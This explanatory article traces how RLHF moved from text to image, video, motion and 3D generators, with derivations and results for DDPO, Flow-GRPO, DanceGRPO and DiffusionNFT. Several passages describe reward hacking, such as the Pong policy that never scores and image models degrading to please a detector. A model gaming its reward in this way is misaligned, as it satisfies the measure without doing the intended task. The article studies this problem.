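# How RLHF methods moved between text, video, human motion and 3D generation

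## What is RLHF, and what does it need from a generative model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model on people's judgements of its outputs. Typically, a person compares two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI and other chatbot developers made the technique standard for text in the early 2020s. From about 2023, researchers adapted it to image generators and then, mostly building on that work, to models that produce video, human motion and 3D objects. The term, used broadly, covers both methods that fit a separate model to predict the judgements and methods that train on the judgements directly.

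Nearly all of the research is still on text. A revision of *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) used Google Scholar counts from July 2025 to show that 98% of studies on aligning models with human preferences dealt with language models and 2% with diffusion models, the family behind most image and video generators. Such counts are crude, but the size of the gap helps explain why most of the borrowed methods came from text.

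### Movement came first

RLHF in its modern form began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the score that normally drives such training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system, called the policy, so that its choices earn more of some numerical reward. The paper based this reward on people's judgments. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy in action and picked the one they preferred, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare.

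Three processes ran side by side. In the first, the policy acted, and a standard algorithm updated it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, the software picked pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. In the third, a neural network called the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far to predict which clip the person would choose, and its predictions became the reward for the first process.

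On eight simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds on average, so the total was less than an hour of work. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy improved on most of them and matched ordinary training on some, but it never cleared the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result from real human feedback comes from a single run, so differences between individual tasks deserve little weight. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour.

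Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that learning from rankings was already an established topic. They scaled it up by collecting human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment and using the reward model in place of human feedback for the rest.

That substitution can lead the policy to learn the wrong behaviour. In one test, the team gathered all the comparisons (simulated ones, in this case) at the start of training instead of continuing to collect them as the policy changed. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. It learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced rallies that repeated the same sequence forever.

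Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, and they prove that this almost never holds. Over the set of all stochastic policies, it requires one of the two reward functions to be constant. So any informative but imperfect reward model can in principle be hacked, and in practice much depends on how strongly training optimizes it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the score is flawed from cases where the learner finds a glitch in its environment, but acknowledges that the two overlap. Generative models mostly encounter flawed scores, since their environment is often little more than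 a prompt and a scorer.

### The text pipeline

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage. For simple matters of style, such as positive sentiment, 5,000 of these choices were enough, and judges preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

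Summarisation used 60,000 labeller choices and worked less well. The tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked the results better than human-written reference summaries, but no better than a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. One explanation is that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied text, so the models learned to copy as well as to match the labellers' other preferences.

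The version that most later work takes as its template is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from GPT-3 in three stages:

1. Supervised tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Each ranking contains every pair within it, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter model learned from these to give any answer a score.
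3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 further prompts the tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights. This stage used no new human labels.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result barely changed on prompts that users had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to the stated preferences of their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

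Later methods drop some of these components. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each output against others for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward (Ma, Wei and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, 2026).

### From comparisons to an objective

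A comparison only tells you which of two outputs won. Reinforcement learning wants a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x_A$ and $x_B$ for two outputs, and $r(c,x)$ for the score of an output. The probability that a person prefers $x_A$ is

$$P(x_A \succ x_B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,x_A)}}{e^{r(c,x_A)} + e^{r(c,x_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,x_A) - r(c,x_B))}}$$

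If the two outputs score 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. The scale has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

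Christiano and colleagues used the same formula, but they scored a clip by adding up a predicted reward for each step. This difference matters for any output that unfolds over time, because one judgment of the whole clip has to be divided among its steps. Working out which step, frame or region of an output earned the reward is called credit assignment. A comparison of two clips was considerably more useful for training the reward model than a comparison of two single frames, although it was less useful per frame shown.

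With a reward model in hand, the training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho,\; x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}\big[\, r_\phi(c,x) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the collection of prompts, $p_\theta$ is the model in training with weights $\theta$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, which stay fixed during this stage. The first term is the average reward of the model's current outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures this drift as the average of $\log\,(p_\theta(x \mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c))$ over the model's own outputs, and $\beta$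 scales the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, then with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer loses about 0.3 from its reward, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the penalty. It preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style experiments, people judged only the style, so the penalty was also needed to retain the reference model's coherence and relevance. Without it, they note, maximising a sentiment score would lead to incoherent text. Loosening the penalty raised the reward but made the writing less natural.

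### Four kinds of output as data

The prompt, output and score in RLHF could belong to any kind of generator, not just a language model, so the method looks portable. But the outputs differ greatly between text, video, human motion and 3D.

Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries). Video is a sequence of frames, each a grid of pixel colours, although most current systems generate a compressed version and decode it into pixels at the end. Human motion data is usually a table of joint positions or rotations over time, without any images. Storing the positions of a 22-joint skeleton takes 66 coordinates per frame.

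3D objects can be represented in several formats. A mesh describes a surface as small polygons joined at their corners. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small network that takes a point in space and returns the object's opacity and colour there. To make a picture, a renderer follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and combines the colours and opacities along it. A set of 3D Gaussians represents the object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs.

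Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, point out that motion and 3D objects both describe structure in space, one as an articulated body that changes over time and the other as fixed geometry and appearance. They add that a plausible rendering proves neither physical validity nor complete geometry. Someone judging a 3D chair normally sees only a few pictures of it, while someone judging a paragraph can read the whole output.

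### How the generators work

Autoregressive models, which include nearly all well-known language models, write one token at a time. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \prod_{k} p_\theta(x_k \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The model already computes the token probabilities when it generates text.

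Diffusion models generate data by removing random noise in many steps. Training mixes a real example $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ vary with $t$, so the mixture ranges from almost pure data to almost pure noise. To generate, the standard sampler starts with pure noise and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean the network computes and whose variance follows a preset schedule. Each step refines the whole image, video or pose sequence at once, so the output gradually goes from blurry to sharp.

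Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models, but the network learns a velocity instead of predicting noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a point should travel to get from noise to data. In the simplest version, rectified flow, a straight line connects a noise sample $z$ to a real example $x$, so the point at time $t$ is $(1-t)z + tx$ and the velocity along the line is $x - z$. Many such lines cross at any given point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network's best prediction there is the average velocity of all the lines through that point, and that following these averages transforms the noise distribution into the data distribution. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports an early comparison in which flow matching beat a diffusion objective on likelihood, sample quality and speed with the same architecture. Generation normally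 starts from a random point and follows the learned velocities with no further randomness.

The type of generator used for each modality is mostly a matter of convention, and there are exceptions. Ma and colleagues review a growing body of work on diffusion language models, which start with fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps. These models share much of the difficulty in computing probabilities that other diffusion models have.

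3D generation long relied on a procedure that fits none of these descriptions. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, had no large collection of labelled 3D objects to train on, so they used an image generator, Google's Imagen, as a critic. For each text prompt they started a radiance field with random weights and repeated one short loop. Render the object from a random camera position. Add noise to the picture. Let the frozen image model predict the noise, given the prompt. The difference between the predicted noise and the noise really added indicates how the pixels should change to look more like a picture of the prompt, and the renderer, being differentiable, passes that correction back to the object. They call this score distillation sampling. In symbols, if $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the object, $x = g(\psi)$ for its rendering, $\hat\epsilon$ for the predicted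 noise and $w(t)$ for a weighting of the noise levels, the update follows

$$\nabla_\psi \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t; c, t) - \epsilon\big)\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \psi} \right]$$

The full derivative includes another factor, the image model's response to a change in its input. Poole and colleagues left it out because it took a lot of compute and was poorly conditioned at low noise, and they found that the update worked without it. The radiance field is also optional. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) treats both the image model and the type of 3D representation as interchangeable.

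The image model evaluates only one view at a time, and a face improves any single picture of a dog. In the plainest version of the method, a prompt for a bulldog in a pirate hat therefore produced a dog with several faces. Poole and colleagues got better shapes by adding words such as "back view" to the prompt according to the camera angle, varying the lighting, and sometimes rendering the object without colour. The version without these changes scored highest on an automatic test of how well unlit colour renderings matched their captions, so the metric rewarded the faulty geometry.

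A more basic problem for RLHF is that the procedure produces a single object without improving a generator. One object took 15,000 rounds and about an hour and a half on a machine with four TPU chips, and the next prompt starts again from random weights. Making nine candidates for a labeller to rank, as in InstructGPT, would take over 13 hours on that machine. The candidates might also be too similar for the labeller to prefer one over another, because Poole and colleagues report that different random seeds gave nearly the same result.

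### The missing probability

Diffusion and flow-matching models have no such difficulty in producing varied candidates. Their problem sits in the reinforcement-learning stage, which uses the probability of an output twice. The KL penalty contains it, as the ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The weight update needs it as well. PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which rest on the identity

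$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(c,x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\big]$$

RLHF training samples an output from the model, then changes the weights to raise that output's log-probability in proportion to its reward. An autoregressive model calculates this log-probability, $\log p_\theta(x \mid c)$, by adding up the log-probabilities it has already computed for each token. DPO skips the reward model but still needs the probabilities of both outputs in each preference pair.

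A diffusion model can arrive at the same picture along countless noisy paths, and the probability of the picture is the sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so ordinary diffusion training optimises a bound on the log-probability instead. Black, Janner and colleagues explain in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the same problem makes many conventional reinforcement-learning algorithms hard to apply to diffusion models.

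The exact likelihood of an output can be computed for a deterministic version of a diffusion model. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) derives this version, a differential equation that carries noise to data without random steps, and shows how to compute the likelihood of any input by following it. Flow-matching models already use this kind of equation. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), training on that likelihood means running a numerical solver at every optimisation step, which can require too much computation for large models. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) notes that the random sampler still has no exact likelihood for a given output, and that when the network is imperfect, the standard training objective no longer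 guarantees a bound on how far the deterministic version strays from the data.

The probability of an individual denoising step is much easier to compute. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known centre and width, so its log-probability is, apart from a constant, minus the squared distance between the point drawn and the centre, divided by twice the variance. Black and colleagues built their method on this fact, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) restates it for newer samplers. For a picture made in 50 random steps, the exact probability of each step can be computed even though the probability of the finished picture is not readily available. A flow-matching model in its normal deterministic mode makes no random choices after the starting noise is drawn, so it has no step probabilities to raise or lower.

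## How was reinforcement learning adapted to models that remove noise?

In 2023, two groups applied reinforcement learning to image generators by treating each denoising step as an action with a known probability. Black and colleagues called their method Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), and Fan, Watkins and colleagues called theirs DPOK.

### Each denoising step as an action

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In DDPO, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the slightly cleaner picture that the sampler draws next. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a reward model scores the finished picture.

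Suppose the sampler goes from pure noise $x_T$ to a finished picture $x_0$ in $T$ steps. Each step depends only on the picture before it, so the probability of the whole path is a product:

$$p_\theta(x_T,\dots,x_0 \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$$

The expected reward is an average over paths, weighted by this probability. To differentiate it, use the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. What remains is

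$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

An average over generated pictures is also an average over the denoising paths that produced them. Each run of the sampler draws one path, so researchers can estimate the average from sampled runs without adding up all the paths that lead to the same picture.

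Each term in the sum is simple because each step is a Gaussian draw. If the network puts the centre at $\mu_\theta$ and the variance is $\sigma_t^2$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that centre is $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. If the centre for one pixel was 0.50 and the random draw was 0.56, multiplying the gradient by a positive reward moves the centre towards 0.56, and multiplying it by a negative reward moves the centre away. The final reward is therefore used as evidence about whether the random part of each step helped.

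Many rewards are never negative, though. The update then moves the centre towards every draw, only more strongly for good pictures than for bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the picture. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* notes, can greatly reduce its variance. The reward minus the baseline, sometimes rescaled, is called the advantage.

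### Scoring outputs against their own group

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in language models, takes the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, the reward function scores them, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely.

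An output's advantage is often calculated by subtracting the mean reward of the group of outputs for the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 then give the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a group of nearly equal outputs produces as strong an update as a group with real differences. If the small differences are mostly error in the reward model, the update trains the model on that error. *Advantage Weighted Matching* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, to avoid adding bias.

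In a language model, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The version for image and video generators replaces tokens with denoising steps. For step $t$ of output $i$, it computes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\Big),\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}$$

and maximises the average of $J_{i,t}$ over all outputs and steps, usually minus a KL penalty. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares how probable a step is now with how probable it was when the sampler took it. It allows several weight updates from one batch of outputs, which are slow to generate. The clipping comes from PPO. Once a good step has become more than $1+\delta$ times as probable as before, the objective stops rising, so there is no incentive to push it further on the same evidence.

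### Adding randomness to flow matching

By 2025, flow matching was the dominant choice for new image and video generators, but its deterministic sampler gives no step probabilities for GRPO to use. GRPO also has to compare different attempts to learn, and in *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider the starting noise alone too little randomness for that.

Their solution is to add noise during sampling without changing what the model generates overall. Papers in this area count time from data to noise, the reverse of the description of rectified flow above. A noisy picture is $x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, the velocity is $\epsilon-x$, and generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$. The normal sampler follows $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$. Liu and colleagues replace it with

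$$dx_t = \Big[\,v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

where $dw$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is easier to understand than it looks. Substitute the definitions of $x_t$ and the velocity, and everything cancels except $\epsilon$, so it is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture. Time runs backwards during generation, so $dt$ is negative and this term removes somewhat more noise than the normal path would. The last term puts fresh noise back, and the two balance.

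The new path has the same marginal distributions as the old one, meaning that at any given $t$, half-finished pictures from the two samplers are distributed identically, even though the individual paths differ. The pretrained network therefore needs no retraining, because it still receives the kind of noisy picture it learned from. The match is exact for infinitely small steps and approximate for the ten or so that training uses. Liu and colleagues contrast their method with a text-to-speech method from about the same time, which had to retrain its network to predict both a mean and a variance for the velocity.

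Adding noise to the sampler makes each step a Gaussian draw again, so its probability is easy to compute. The KL penalty for each step is also easy to compute, because it is the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained model and the reference model, times a known factor.

Liu and colleagues set the amount of noise with a single number $a$, where $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. The reward rose slowly when $a$ was 0.1 and much faster when it was 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much more noise than that ruined the pictures, which then earned no reward. They also trained on rougher pictures, sampled in 10 steps instead of 40, which sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward. The trained model still used 40 steps at test time.

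They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image generator, with three rewards. GenEval is an automatic benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects, number, colours and positions. For example, a picture of three giraffes gets a counting score of 0.75 if the prompt specified four. The text-rendering reward counts the character edits needed to turn the writing in the picture into the requested words. Both are verifiable rewards, computed by a rule instead of a learned model of taste. The third, PickScore, is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, so only the training that uses PickScore is RLHF.

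GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, against 84% for GPT-4o, and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. The most dramatic gain was in placing objects correctly relative to each other, from 24% to 99%. Liu and colleagues also trained each version without the KL penalty and measured picture quality on separate prompts with DeQA, an automatic quality rating:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Picture quality (DeQA) |
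|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | GenEval 0.63; text 0.59; PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

Without the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score with much worse pictures, a clear case of reward hacking. Training on PickScore didn't lower the quality rating, but without the penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. The penalty mostly prevented these problems but made training longer, and some prompts still produced hacked outputs.

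Since the GenEval reward uses the benchmark's own detector and prompt templates, a score of 95% partly measures how well the model fits that detector. Liu and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over beyond the training setup. On 20 object classes left out of training, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On a different benchmark of complex prompts, scores for flat spatial relations nearly doubled, while the texture score fell slightly. These results suggest the model learned something general about layout and counting, but less than the 95% score implies.

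### One method for images and video

At nearly the same time, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a wider range of generators in *DanceGRPO*. The image models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older diffusion model, and FLUX, a flow-matching model. The video models were HunyuanVideo, which generates clips from text, and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given picture. Their stochastic sampler for flow matching uses the same idea as Flow-GRPO's, and they wrote the diffusion sampler in the same form so that one training procedure could work for both kinds of model.

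The five rewards were image aesthetics, agreement between image and prompt, the visual quality of video, the quality of its motion, and a version that turned a score into pass or fail. When several rewards were used, each was normalised within the group and the advantages were added up, because raw scores come on different scales. Training only on HPS-v2.1, a model of human image preferences, made pictures look "oily" and lowered FLUX's GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a reward for agreement with the prompt raised the score to 0.687 instead.

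Earlier methods gave every sample its own starting noise. Xue and colleagues found that this always led to reward hacking and unstable training on video, so they start all the outputs for one prompt from the same noise. Differences in reward within a group then come entirely from the random draws made during denoising, which are the actions that training adjusts. The method needs a random sampler, because a deterministic one would make all the outputs in a group identical.

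They also train on only a random 60% of the steps in each path. In tests with the image version of HunyuanVideo, the first 30% of steps, when the picture is mostly noise, contributed far more than their share to the improvement. But training on those alone did worse than training on every step, probably because the model wasn't trained on the later steps, which refine the image. They used a tiny clipping range, $\delta=0.0001$.

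On Stable Diffusion, DanceGRPO training with the HPS-v2.1 reward model raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO and 0.241 for an online version of DPO. ReFL, which passes the derivative of the reward straight back into the generator, came close at 0.357, but it needs a differentiable reward model and uses a lot of memory on video. DanceGRPO reports that DDPO's objective always diverged when combined with the stochastic sampler for flow matching. It also describes DDPO and DPOK as unstable beyond small sets of prompts, such as fewer than 100, whereas DanceGRPO trained on more than 10,000. One difference is that DanceGRPO computes advantages within each prompt's group, while the earlier methods compute them across all prompts, which mixes hard prompts with easy ones.

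HunyuanVideo's visual-quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, which Xue and colleagues report as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages deserve little weight, because the zero point of a learned scale is arbitrary and the model that gave the scores also provided the training reward. Human evaluation is better evidence. In tests using 240 prompts for FLUX and 200 for each of the video models, artists consistently preferred the trained models' outputs.

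Training on images alone gave poor video results, so Xue and colleagues trained on generated clips, which took 64 GPUs compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion. Finding a usable reward was also hard. They rejected one video reward model because its scores were unstable and another because its individual ratings were inaccurate. The model they chose gave three ratings, but they dropped its rating for agreement with the prompt because it was also unstable.

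Xue and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about the KL penalty. They saw little difference without it and leave it out by default. But they show that after training, different seeds tend to give similar images, which is the loss of variety that Liu and colleagues prevented with the penalty. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a reward curve doesn't measure how similar the outputs are to each other.

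### Training on the noising process

All of these methods work only with a random sampler, and they must keep the intermediate pictures during training to compute the probability of each step. Two later methods avoid this by going back to ordinary diffusion training, which adds noise to clean pictures. They apply it to the model's own outputs, with a loss that takes the rewards into account.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* begins with an analysis of what DDPO does. DDPO compares the network's prediction with the next picture on the path, which is itself still noisy. Ordinary training compares it with a clean picture. The paper proves that, apart from errors due to the finite number of steps, both comparisons have the same best solution, but the noisy one has a higher variance. If the current noise level is $t$ and the next one is $s$, the extra variance in each dimension is

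$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2 s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}$$

At $t=0.5$, a step down to $s=0.4$ adds 3.2 to the variance, and a smaller step to $s=0.45$ adds 8.1. These increases are substantial because the variance with a clean target averages at most 4 at $t=0.5$. In ordinary training runs on two small image collections, networks with noisy targets learned in the right direction but took considerably longer than those with clean targets to reach the same quality.

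The remedy is to use the clean picture. The model generates a group of pictures, the reward gives each an advantage $A_i$, and the weight update follows

$$-A_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $w(t)$ weights the noise levels. For a good picture, this reduces the ordinary training loss, so the network learns to make more pictures like it. For a bad one, it increases the loss. It is still a policy gradient, but it replaces the log-probability of the finished picture with the bound that ordinary diffusion training uses.

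Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without the probability altogether. They convert each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, by comparing it with the group's average. If the conversion scales the four rewards from the earlier example by their standard deviation, they become 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\big\|v^{+}_\theta-v\big\|^2+(1-r)\,\big\|v^{-}_\theta-v\big\|^2\Big]$$

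$$v^{+}_\theta=(1-\eta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}+\eta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^{-}_\theta=(1+\eta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}-\eta\,v_\theta$$

Here $v=\epsilon-x_0$ is the ordinary target, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the pictures, and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. With $\eta=1$, $v^{+}_\theta$ is the new model's prediction and $v^{-}_\theta$ is its mirror image around the old one. Suppose the old velocity at some point is 1.0 and a bad picture has a target of 1.4. Fitting the mirror image to 1.4 puts the new prediction at 0.6, so it moves as far away from the bad picture's target as it would have moved towards a good picture with the same target.

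When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which uses the bad pictures, the reward collapsed almost at once. They contrast this with language models, where training only on the good answers remains a strong baseline.

DiffusionNFT and *Advantage Weighted Matching* work with any sampler, including fast deterministic ones, and only need to store the finished pictures. DiffusionNFT got better results with deterministic samplers than with random ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* did about equally well with both kinds. Different starting noises give enough variety within a group, so one of Flow-GRPO's reasons for adding noise doesn't apply to these methods. Both methods can also train without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference.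 Guidance makes reinforcement learning slower and more complicated.

Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time across four tasks. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 in about 1,000 training iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT started lower, at 0.24, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does badly without guidance. Some of its improvement therefore made up for the lack of guidance, but its final score was still higher. A single DiffusionNFT model trained on five rewards scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering, whereas the Flow-GRPO model trained for GenEval scored 0.66 on text rendering.

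*Advantage Weighted Matching* reports speed-ups in GPU-hours of 19 times on text rendering and almost 35 times on PickScore with the same image generator. On FLUX, a larger model, the speed-ups were about 8.5 and 6.8 times. For GenEval, the paper reports 16.5 times in its main results but 8 times in a figure caption. The PickScore speed-up also depends heavily on when training stops. Matching Flow-GRPO's score took 28 GPU-hours instead of 956, but raising it by another 4% brought the total to 992. In both papers, the developers of the faster method ran the comparison, so the exact multiples are uncertain. However, training on the noising process is probably faster, since two independent groups found large gains from the same change.

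### Dividing one reward among many steps

GRPO's advantage has the same value at every denoising step, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, so it assigns credit crudely. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture has three. The early, high-noise steps determined the composition and the late ones only refined details such as fur, but GRPO makes all of them less likely.

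Over many samples, most of this cancels out. The random draws in the late steps have no systematic relation to the number of giraffes, so they get blamed about as often as they get praised, and the average update still points the right way. But each individual update contains a lot of noise from steps that had nothing to do with the reward, so learning is slower than it could be. (Video adds a separate problem, dividing credit among frames.)

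A simple improvement is to give more weight to the steps that matter most. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that concentrate the reward on high-noise steps. TempFlow-GRPO weights steps by noise level, and MixGRPO samples randomly only within a sliding window of steps and deterministically elsewhere. *Advantage Weighted Matching* reports that TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval and trained 2.8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

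Chen and colleagues object that such methods use the same weighting for every reward. An object counter can score a picture as soon as the layout is clear, but a reward for fine detail is hard to predict until the picture is almost clean. They therefore estimate the noise levels at which each reward's score becomes predictable.

One method measures how much each denoising step adds to the expected reward. It takes good pictures from a stronger generator, adds noise up to a given level, and has the model in training produce 16 finished pictures from each. If the results still score well, the noisy picture already contained whatever the reward measures. Repeating this at every noise level shows how much the average score changes from one level to the next. With the settings used, the gain at a step is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two averages. If the average reward is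 0.4 when starting from one level and 0.6 from the next cleaner level, the gain is about 0.41.

The gains then determine a table of weights, with a row for each reward and a column for each step. Each row must add up to the share of influence the user gave that reward, and all columns must have the same total, so that no step dominates. In an example with two rewards of equal share and two steps, the first reward has normalised gains of 1.6 at the noisy step and 0.4 at the clean one, while the second has gains of 1 at both. The method gives the first reward weights of 0.32 and 0.18, and the second 0.18 and 0.32. The second reward gets more weight at the clean step, despite having equal gains at both, because the column totals must be equal.

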